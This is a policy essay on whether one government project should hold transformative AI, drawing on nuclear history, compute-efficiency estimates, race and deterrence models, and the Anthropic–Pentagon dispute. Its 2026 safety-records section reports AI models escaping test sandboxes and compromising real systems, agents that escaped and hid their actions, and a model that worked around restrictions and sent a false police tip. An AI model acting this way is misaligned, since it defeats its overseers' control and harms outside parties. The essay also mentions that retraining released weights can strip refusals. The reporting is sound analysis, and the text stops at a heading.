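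Presidential control began partly to restrain the generals. After the bombing of Nagasaki, Truman ordered that nobody use another atomic bomb without his express permission. His administration also left almost all of the stockpile with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission because it feared the military would use the weapons too soon, according to President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. From Eisenhower's presidency onward, the military had custody of nearly every weapon, but it still needed presidential authority, direct or delegated, to use one.

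Custody means having physical access to a weapon, while authority means having the right to order its use. Under Truman, the Atomic Energy Commission had custody and the president had authority, so he needed the Commission to hand over a bomb before it could be used. This handover became too slow once bombers had to be ready to take off at short notice, and later when missiles could arrive in half an hour. The United States therefore lost one of its checks on nuclear war for practical military reasons, without anyone deciding that a president should have more power.

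The same thing could happen with AI. If a company keeps the model weights and a government decides on military uses, custody and authority are again separate, as they are when an agency buys access under a contract. An army that needed AI to react within seconds would have a strong argument for keeping the weights on its own computers, and a court or legislature might find that argument hard to reject.

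Aschenbrenner takes comfort from how well democracies have controlled their nuclear weapons. However, nuclear weapons are almost useless for gaining power at home, so presidents have had little temptation to abuse them. A president could use AI every day, without killing anyone, to find dissidents and replace disobedient civil servants, which nuclear weapons can't do.

Nuclear orders also differ in that they still pass through people. In the last days of Nixon's presidency, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly told commanders to check with him before carrying out unusual orders from the White House, though he had no clear legal authority to do so. An AI system that launched the weapons itself would check with him only if someone had designed it to.

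Gibbons thinks the heads of frontier companies have similar power, because a few individuals decide whether to release models that could eventually harm millions of people. This is a good reason to require more than one person's consent, but it applies to both a chief executive and a president, so it doesn't settle which of them should hold the AI.

### How AI differs from the bomb

Gibbons points out that a president who launches missiles causes the deaths directly, whereas the harm from releasing an AI model depends mostly on what its users do. Some may use it for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Gibbons also quotes two other experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no real equivalent to the public release of a general-purpose technology that people can keep improving.

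A company can sometimes reverse a release. Anthropic was able to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 18 days, as Rasser recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), because the weights were on computers it controlled. Nobody can suspend a model whose weights thousands of people have already downloaded.

AI is also much more useful to civilians than nuclear technology has been. This is a difference of degree, since the consultants of 1946 worried a great deal about peaceful atomic energy. They hoped operators could "denature" some fissile material by mixing in other isotopes, so that it would run a reactor but be hard to use in a bomb. Denaturing turned out to do little to keep plutonium out of weapons. AI companies now hope to make models safe for the public by training them to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can retrain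 the model to comply.

Nuclear weapons programs are also easier to detect than AI programs. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet test within days, and Truman announced the test less than four weeks after it took place. A successful training run releases no such debris. Foreign spies may notice a huge data center under construction, but they could easily misjudge how good the model inside it is.

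Finally, unlike a bomb, an AI model might pursue aims of its own. Governments could make nuclear weapons safer with better switches, codes and procedures because engineers knew what they wanted the weapon to do and could test the parts. If developers can't tell what goals a model has, a government could copy all of these precautions and still lose control of the model.

#### Stealing a model

Fuchs saved Soviet scientists time, but he couldn't give them plutonium. They had to build a reactor and a chemical plant to make it before they could use what he had told them, whereas a spy who steals model weights gets the finished model.

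A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would fit on a one-terabyte portable drive, which is small enough for a pocket and sold in ordinary shops. Sixteen H100 chips together have 1.28 terabytes of memory, enough to run at least one copy.

A thief with few chips couldn't run enough copies of a stolen model to do AI research on a large scale, so they would still be much weaker than the developer. A rival government with large data centers could run thousands of copies the same week it stole the model. To keep a monopoly, a state would have to prevent every such theft.

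### Uranium and chips as points of control

Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Both pass through a small number of expensive facilities, and inspectors can count them. Chips are even easier to control in one respect, because they wear out or become obsolete within several years, whereas plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years. A country that could no longer get chips would gradually fall behind.

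The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, and for decades inspectors have treated 8 kilograms as roughly what a country needs to make one. But the amount of computation that a given AI model needs keeps falling, so a limit that is safe this year may be dangerous in three years.

Leading models also take less compute to train than many people thought. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026).

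California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOPs of training compute. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said a rule based on this number alone could miss some capable models and had left the Hugging Face incident outside the regulations. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

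#### How quickly the requirement falls

The best recent estimate of how fast training becomes more efficient comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. For models that share a training recipe, they describe capability C as rising with the logarithm of the number of training operations F:

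C = k ln F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the methods. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, while k averaged 0.168. The computation needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six. After three years the same result would need 1/6³, or 1/216, of the computation.

The estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data to calculate k for only three model families, all versions of Meta's LLaMA, and the results ranged from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year. When they looked at the models with the most efficient methods instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to about ninefold. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the sixfold figure but uses about threefold to be conservative, the same estimate as in *Mechanisms to Verify International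 Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

The choice makes a big difference to whether small groups could catch up. The following table starts from a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today, and assumes that H100s run at the same speed as in the earlier calculations about MIRI's treaty:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations needed after three years | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
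| None | 10²⁶ | 198 years | 3.2 years |
| Threefold | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.3 years | 43 days |
| Sixfold | 4.6 × 10²³ | 11 months | 5 days |
| Ninefold | 1.4 × 10²³ | 3 months | 38 hours |

MIRI's treaty would let anyone keep up to sixteen H100s without monitoring. If the sixfold estimate is right, a cluster that would now need two centuries to train one of today's leading models could do it in under a year by the end of 2029.

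In practice it would take longer. Sixteen chips might not have enough memory to train such a model, even if they could run it. A small group would also first have to learn the improved methods, many of which companies keep secret. Ho and colleagues also had to assume that efficiency improves equally fast for large and small training runs.

But cheaper hardware would let more groups afford to train AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. Together with a sixfold gain a year from better methods, that would cut the cost of a training run to about 1/475 in three years. A run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $210,000, or about $1.7 million if the gain from methods were threefold a year. Many criminal organizations could afford either amount.

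Today's chips are much closer to uranium than to clay in scarcity, but each improvement in training methods slightly increases the number of computers that could be used to train dangerous AI. Inspectors would therefore have to watch more and more computers, a problem the consultants of 1946 would have recognized.

#### Measuring something else

A government could try to limit capability directly instead of counting operations. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks, because pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

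Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Kaplan would rather combine tests of finished models with checks on whether they can evade monitoring and how much they contribute to building their successors. That is sensible, but inspectors would need closer access to the models, and more cooperation from the people who run them, than they would need to count chips.

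The disclosure about Claude alarmed some people who had hoped to enforce a treaty by monitoring computers. The next day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, called it "really bad news" for most such proposals. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that "most" Claude models may not include the strongest ones. He guesses that Fable 5 needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and that an equally good model would still need about 10²⁶ with this year's better methods. If the really dangerous abilities appear only in models that need that much computation, inspectors have more time. A third user thought that secret projects would be easier than people had assumed, so a pause couldn't last as long.

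These are outsiders' guesses at figures that companies keep secret, but they suggest that a monopoly enforced through chips would work best against rivals who want to match the current frontier. It would be much less useful against people who are content with a model that was at the frontier three years ago, which may be good enough for someone who wants to make a biological weapon.

### Whether anyone could hold a monopoly

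The US government could probably enforce a monopoly at home for a few years, while it still has plenty of leverage over the few companies that can train a frontier model.

The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, even though no other country was close to having a bomb in 1945. In AI, the best Chinese models are some months behind the best American ones. If methods become six times as efficient each year, a developer whose methods are six months out of date can make up the difference with about 2.4 times as much computation. Export controls on chips make that harder for Chinese companies, but they can't protect an American lead from theft.

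An American monopoly on superintelligence might last longer than the one on the atomic bomb if, as Forethought fears, superintelligence let its owner disarm everyone else. In the late 1940s the United States didn't try to stop the Soviet program by force. It had few bombs, the Red Army could have overrun much of Europe, and Americans did not want another war. A government with superintelligence might think it could act without risking such a war. But its rivals would have strong reason to stop it before it reached that point, perhaps by sabotage.

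Models with published weights are even harder to deal with. The best of them are Chinese, and people all over the world already have copies. If a government outlawed private possession tomorrow, it would start months ahead of models that anyone could already have downloaded. It could punish companies that offered these models to the public, but to find every copy it would have to search private computers. The Atomic Energy Commission never had to do this, because uranium can't be copied and hardly anyone kept it at home.

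A monopoly would therefore be most likely to succeed if the United States and China held it jointly and kept everyone else from training more powerful models. They would have to control the supply of chips, agree to stop publishing model weights, and start before small groups could train such models with the chips they already had. Each government would also have to believe that the other wasn't secretly using the arrangement to get ahead, which is much the same problem that defeated the Baruch Plan in 1946.

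## Whether one government project would be safer than several companies

A government that held a monopoly on transformative AI, even for a few years, would still have to build it without losing control of it or letting someone steal it. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared a single project with competing companies in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They count the West as having a single project if only one organization there trains the most capable models from scratch. Several companies that each need official permission to train still count as several projects.

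### What a merger would change

The clearest benefit of merging companies into one project is that developers would no longer have domestic rivals pushing them to hurry their testing, though foreign rivals still might. Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefit to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project can compete with each other, and a regulator could slow several companies down without merging them. Competition also does some good, because companies scrutinize each other's models and publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

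Some evidence from 2026 supports each side. Researchers at Amazon found the way around Fable 5's safeguards, and they might never have been allowed to try if the model had been built in a single classified project. But Anthropic set itself a much shorter waiting period between models than Amodei recommends, so competition was probably making it less careful than it wanted to be.

The effect on the US lead over China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled all its AI chips, it might build AGI sooner, and a longer lead would give it time to pause at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own companies in response, or try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. If the merger sped up both countries by four months, the lead would stay the same and both would reach the dangerous stage four months earlier. Bureaucracy and a loss of new ideas might also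 make a merged project slower than the companies. And if politicians had created the project to beat China, they would find it hard to pause at the dangerous stage.

Merging the companies' projects into one government project would leave thieves with fewer security systems to attack, and the government could give the project its best protection. But spies would want the project's model more than they want any one company's, so they might attack it earlier and harder. A very large project would also have more employees to bribe and more buildings to break into. Hadshar and Davidson think a merger would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and minor states than from China, which has the most skilled spies and would have the strongest motive.

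One commenter on the analysis used hypothetical numbers to show why several companies might be worse. Suppose spies have a 50% chance of stealing from a single project and a 33% chance of stealing from each of three companies. The chance that they steal from at least one company is 1 − 0.67³, or about 70%. To match the single project, each company would have to cut its risk to about 21%. Another commenter said that several projects are only as secure as the weakest one, which is right if their models are about equally good. The government could require the same strict security at every company, and Hadshar and Davidson expect that it would, though they say they are not security experts.

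#### The verdict and the objections to it

Hadshar and Davidson tentatively conclude that a merger is "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. A single project would have no Western competitor with the expertise to expose abuses, and it would have less incentive to sell its best AI to the public. It would also be closer to the president, whose limited attention would not be split among several projects. They also say that nobody should be very confident that a merger would be good.

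Whether one government project would be safer depends partly on how likely AI is to escape control. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong aims below 10%, lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. If a merger cut that chance by a fifth, it would lower the risk by only one percentage point for someone who puts it at 5%, and a slightly higher risk of dictatorship could easily cancel that gain. Someone who puts the chance at 50% would expect a ten-point reduction and might reasonably want the merger despite the danger of dictatorship.

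The most serious objection in the comments builds on Bostrom's comparison of inventing technologies to drawing balls from an urn. The commenter argued that each new AGI is another draw, so the world should build as few as possible. A well-behaved AGI doesn't make up for a dangerous one that somebody else builds three months later, because killing people is easier than protecting them. The commenter also thought that regulation strict enough to keep the number down would amount to centralization anyway.

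Someone replied that one careful company might save the others, either by discovering how to control AI or by producing such clear evidence of danger that everyone had to respond. If each project has a 40% chance of discovering a reliable method of control, the chance that at least one of five independent projects succeeds is about 92%. But the discovery helps only if the other four adopt it in time, and a company might not want to give away something so valuable. The person who made this argument thought it applied to AI now and for the next few years, but might not once AI could design weapons capable of ending the world.

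Hadshar and Davidson think how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are. A central project could be limited to training and testing base models, and required to share models nearly as good as its best with companies that adapt and sell them. Alternatively, several projects could each need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Amodei proposed a similar arrangement in November 2026.

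They also reject the common argument that projects should merge early because they will merge eventually anyway. Training costs are rising, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit. A company that automated its research might still pull away from its competitors. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson would have outsiders oversee the leader and would make it sell its competitors the weights of somewhat weaker models, with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. Effective computing power counts better methods as well as more chips.

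### The mathematics of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows how competition can push teams into taking risks they would all rather avoid. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

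A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth se more to the team than losing to a rival, so it gains seε/µ on average. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and those wins are now riskier by ε, so it also loses ε/n. Teams keep cutting safety until the gain and the loss are equal, which happens at

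s = µ/(en)

If µ is at least en, the teams don't cut safety at all. When µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams would each choose a safety level of s = 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each would choose s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ still at 1, the chance of disaster comes to:

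| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less enmity between teams always reduces the danger, and the danger is always lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak has little to lose by taking risks, and a leader that sees a rival close behind will neglect safety to stay ahead.

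Fewer teams are safer in every case in this table, but more teams can be safer when skill matters much more than cutting corners. For example, if µ is 6, e is 0.5 and teams know only their own capability, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. This is because only weak teams take risks in that situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Merging the American companies into one government project would not end the race if China kept its own project. When no team knows its own or any other team's capability, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams (en). Suppose five American companies and one Chinese company have an enmity of 0.25. Then en is 1.5 and, with µ = 1, the risk is 33%. If a merger leaves two national projects whose leaders each regard the other's victory as a disaster (an enmity of 1), en rises to 2 and the risk to 50%. The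 calculation is rough because it gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but a merger could clearly backfire by turning a commercial contest into a national one.

In this model, a worldwide monopoly would carry no risk, because without rivals it would have no reason to cut corners. That result comes from assuming that any team can make its AI perfectly safe by going slowly enough. If MIRI is right that nobody knows how to do this, a lone project could go slowly and still fail. Armstrong and colleagues also don't consider what the winner might do with an AI that works, such as impose a dictatorship.

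### Why a race between states might defeat itself

People who want a national project in order to beat China usually assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. They also assume that states understand this and act rationally to protect themselves. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) concludes that if both assumptions were true, racing would be extremely dangerous.

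If an American superintelligence could disable China's nuclear weapons, Chinese leaders would have good reason to attack the project before it is finished, perhaps with a cyberattack or a limited strike that they hoped would not lead to nuclear war. They might hold off if their spies could steal the results, but then the United States would not have much of a lead.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this. China might not realize what was at stake, but then there would be no need to race. The United States might hide how close it was, but that is unlikely because the data centers are so large. Or China might expect to win, but only if the race were so close that neither side had time for safety.

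A project that got through this stage would be more likely than usual to lose control of its AI. To dominate every other army and every other AI, a superintelligence would probably have to improve very suddenly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. Sudden improvement gives researchers the least time to discover that their methods of control have stopped working. If the project did keep control, the people running it would have the same overwhelming advantage over Congress and the courts that they had over China, so Americans could lose the democracy they had wanted to protect.

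#### How much trust restraint requires

Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their illustration, both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the chance that the other state holds back. Holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, so each state needs to be only about 11% sure that the other will hold back. Inspectors could therefore miss a lot and still give each state enough confidence to hold back.

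The low figure depends on the assumption that racing alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, each state would have to be 50% sure that the other wouldn't race before it held back. If it were worth 11, racing would be better whatever the other state did, as in a prisoner's dilemma. A leader who expects to control the AI and doesn't fear an attack would probably give racing alone a high value, so the argument works best on people who already accept the dangers.

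In another example from Katzke and Futerman, American leaders believe that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control. They also believe that if they don't build it, there is a 20% chance that China will, which they consider as bad as losing control. They will therefore build it, unless inspectors can bring the chance of China building it below 10%.

Inspectors could do that only if they could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI. Katzke and Futerman were optimistic about this in 2024 because they expected such a project to need the largest data centers and to stay separate from the civilian economy. By the end of 2026 it looked less promising, because the companies closest to superintelligence sold their models to the public and Kaplan had disclosed that Anthropic needed less computing power than people had thought.

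None of this makes a race between companies safe. Chinese leaders would have the same reason to attack OpenAI's data centers if they expected the American army to get whatever OpenAI built. But it would be much harder for them to believe that the army wouldn't get what a government project built.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

Other people expect states to threaten each other's AI projects and think such threats could keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would hold back from seeking a monopoly through superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* lists some of the methods Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang foresee, including cyberattacks on data centers and even strikes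 on computers and power supplies. The three say they are describing something that may soon exist, not recommending attacks.

Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI improves gradually, whereas everyone can recognize a nuclear attack. If an American project gets slightly closer to superintelligence every week, China may never see a clear point at which to object. China might also misjudge how capable the AI was, or destroy a data center after training had moved elsewhere. And China's threat of sabotage may not be credible, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

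Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answer that critics have taken the nuclear comparison too literally. They argue that sabotage would come before the danger, as in the campaign against Iran's nuclear program, so it doesn't matter whether anyone could retaliate afterward or knew who had done it. They propose a red line at AI research that runs entirely without people, and expect that reaching superintelligence from there would take months or years, which would give rivals time to act. They also note that nobody has defined exactly which cyberattack would provoke a nuclear response, yet no one has tested that limit by shutting down the American power grid.

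This answers the objection about retaliation better than the one about red lines. Companies already use AI to speed up their research, and a foreign spy would find it hard to tell when that research no longer depended on humans. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* criticizes the red lines as unclear and impossible to monitor. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) likewise warns that states would struggle to observe each other's progress.

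Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raised another problem. A country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to avoid sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat of sabotage can be useful even if it doesn't stop the project. The country would have to spend money on protecting its data centers instead of on research, and it might choose safer methods to avoid an attack. These benefits are much smaller than preventing superintelligence.

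*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that even if the threats worked, they might not work for long, because better chips and algorithms would make projects easier to hide. States would also want AI that strongly favored their own side and policed the other, and those traits might make it more likely to seek power for itself.

A single government project would be easier to sabotage than five companies with data centers across the country. That would help MAIM work, since the threat of sabotage deters only if projects stay visible and vulnerable. But Aschenbrenner and others want a national project mainly because it could move the work into sealed facilities that no foreign spy could enter. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that rivals could see such protection as a drastic escalation. So a government that protected its project well enough to prevent theft might give China a stronger reason to attack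 it.

Some researchers at RAND would rather not rely on threats. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making American AI more resilient so that nobody gains much from attacking it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint. Both ideas would work with several companies, perhaps better than with one project, because an enemy couldn't destroy everything at once.

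### Secrecy

A government project would almost certainly be secret. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025) that this secrecy would be dangerous. He estimated that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after it first appears internally. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to stay silent for longer while they used the AI to build better AIs.

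During that time perhaps a few dozen people would have to find out whether the AI could be trusted. A similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. They would also have to settle questions such as whose side the AI should take in a dispute between the company and the government, and whether to delay everything for a redesign that might let people read its thoughts. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely result is that the people running a superhuman AI would wrongly believe it had the right aims.

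Kokotajlo predicts that even executives who wanted power for themselves would tell the president about the project. If an employee later exposed it, a president who hadn't known about it might shut it down, but one who had been helping to keep it secret would see the employee as a traitor. The White House could call in outside scientists to check the safety work, but it wouldn't call in many because each of them might leak.

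Kokotajlo used to favor secrecy because he thought openness would make the race worse. He changed his mind after concluding that rivals would race as hard as they could anyway, and that the Chinese government would find out even if the American public didn't. The leaders of the Manhattan Project hid it from Congress, partly because they feared losing funding, but the Soviet Union still found out.

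Kokotajlo wants companies to publish scores showing what their best internal models can do, but not the models' weights. They would also publish a "safety case", a document explaining why they believe the public is not in danger. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models, and employees could criticize the safety case in public without asking permission. Criminals and foreign spies would learn some things sooner, but Kokotajlo thinks spies would already have known most of them.

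The race model offers only weak support for secrecy. Ignorance is safest in that model only if teams don't know even their own capability, and a project can't avoid knowing its own. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public. With higher µ, it can be safer for each team to know only its own capability.

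Companies keep secrets too, as OpenAI did about its escaped agents, but a government can classify its work and imprison employees who talk about it. It might also have no American competitors left whose engineers could recognize from outside that something had gone wrong. Several companies are probably better than one government project on secrecy, at least if a law makes them report what they find.

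### Designing a safer government project

If a single project goes ahead anyway, its founders could build in protections from the start. For *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) interviewed experts about how to reduce the risks of such a project, but took no position on whether the United States should have one.

She starts with how bad news would reach senior leaders. Technical teams would report on their models at fixed intervals, after each large increase in effective computing power, and whenever a model showed any ability on a list of dangerous ones. Urgent warnings would go through a system like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president to threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

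An engineer who disagreed with a decision could take the dispute to a panel of experts outside their chain of command, as staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can. A representative would argue the case so that the engineer could stay anonymous.

Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run, much as a Toyota worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. The staff member would ask a designated person to halt the run. That person would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The staff member would have to justify the halt in writing within the hour, and a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. A saboteur could use this to waste an hour, but Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the risk of acting too late is worse.

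Finally, the project would need a supermajority vote from a civilian board of technical experts before it started training, moved from basic training to later stages, used the model internally, or gave it access to more systems. Each time, the technical teams would have to show that the model was safe enough, and work would stop if they couldn't. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet show this for models far more advanced than today's, so she expects pauses to be necessary.

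Her plan also includes auditors, a separate team to estimate risks, limits on automated research, work on verifying treaties, and officials who prepare for crises such as the theft of a model or an attempt to seize power from within.

She thinks a single project has one important advantage over competing companies. It can set one threshold for stopping, and no domestic rival can gain by ignoring it. Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor got ahead. But a federal agency could impose the same threshold on every company, as Amodei proposes, so a single project has a large advantage only if companies would otherwise be weakly regulated. Either way, competition from a foreign rival would create pressure to weaken the threshold.

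Most of the plan would also work in a company. It might be harder to carry out in a government project, because people who wanted a pause would be asking the government to stop its own work. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes letting the president halt training at once and having Congress give the board legal power to refuse permission, which would matter most when the president wanted to continue.

### The safety records of 2026

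Neither companies nor governments have much of a record with very powerful AI, but both had serious failures with the AI of 2026.

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet. The company later edited a record of one incident to make it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of doing real harm.

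Anthropic called this behavior misaligned but narrow. Its models kept to their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never worked together or hid what they had done, unlike the agents in OpenAI's Hugging Face incident. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks attempts to escape a test and alerts a human. Anthropic also found more mistakes in its test environments. Models had exploited these without compromising any outside system.

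On October 9, after the fixes, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, whose system marked it as spam. Fortune and The Business Times reported in October that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable". Anthropic called the incidents' impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

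Anthropic's view of its own risk had also become slightly less reassuring. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk that its models' misaligned actions would contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". By July 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Its August risk report also disclosed a case of agents that had access to sensitive resources without monitoring or restrictions (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*).

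METR reviewed the report's misalignment section in October. Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. It had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made Anthropic's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have thought. So the absence of a catastrophe in 2026 is not good evidence that the company could prevent one with a stronger model.

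METR was able to review AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in an earlier pilot, which its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes. There is no comparable public review of any government's AI.

One well-known government failure of 2026 was an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on February 28. In that war, Palantir's Maven, a military system that uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published in November, describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, too much reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

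What we can learn from the strike about governments and AI depends on its cause. Outdated intelligence could have misled human planners just as badly. If officers stopped checking targets because the system supplied them so quickly, that would be a much better reason to worry about how a government would handle transformative AI under pressure. The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

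The death toll doesn't show that governments are more dangerous than companies, because an army uses AI to choose targets in a war, where even a small error can kill people, while Anthropic was mostly testing its models. Maven also reportedly ran Claude at the time. In June, Amodei said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web. If Claude did contribute, the strike also counts partly as a company's failure.

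A more useful difference between the two records is how quickly the public learned what had gone wrong. The Philadelphia police didn't hear about the false tip for two months, and OpenAI took about as long to disclose that its agents had escaped. Almost nine months after the war with Iran began, the Pentagon still hadn't published its account of the strike on the school. But these are only the failures that somebody noticed and reported, and a secret training project could have had worse ones without anyone outside knowing.

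## Whether a government could be kept within legal limits

A government with transformative AI would still face a constitution, courts and a legislature. It could try to escape their limits by changing the law, replacing suppliers who objected, or training its own model. In 2026 the Pentagon set out to replace Anthropic after the company objected to some military uses of Claude. The lawsuits that followed are the best evidence so far of how American courts handle such disputes.

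### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the arrangement went wrong. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive hacking, but had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and kill people without a human decision.

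In the fall of 2025, Pentagon officials told Anthropic to accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Amodei argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

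On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might endanger military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, since one implies that Anthropic is dangerous and the other that it is essential. Hegseth chose the label, so the courts did not have to decide whether the government can use the act to make a company drop such limits.

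Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The formal paperwork followed on March 3 and relied on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

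#### What the courts decided

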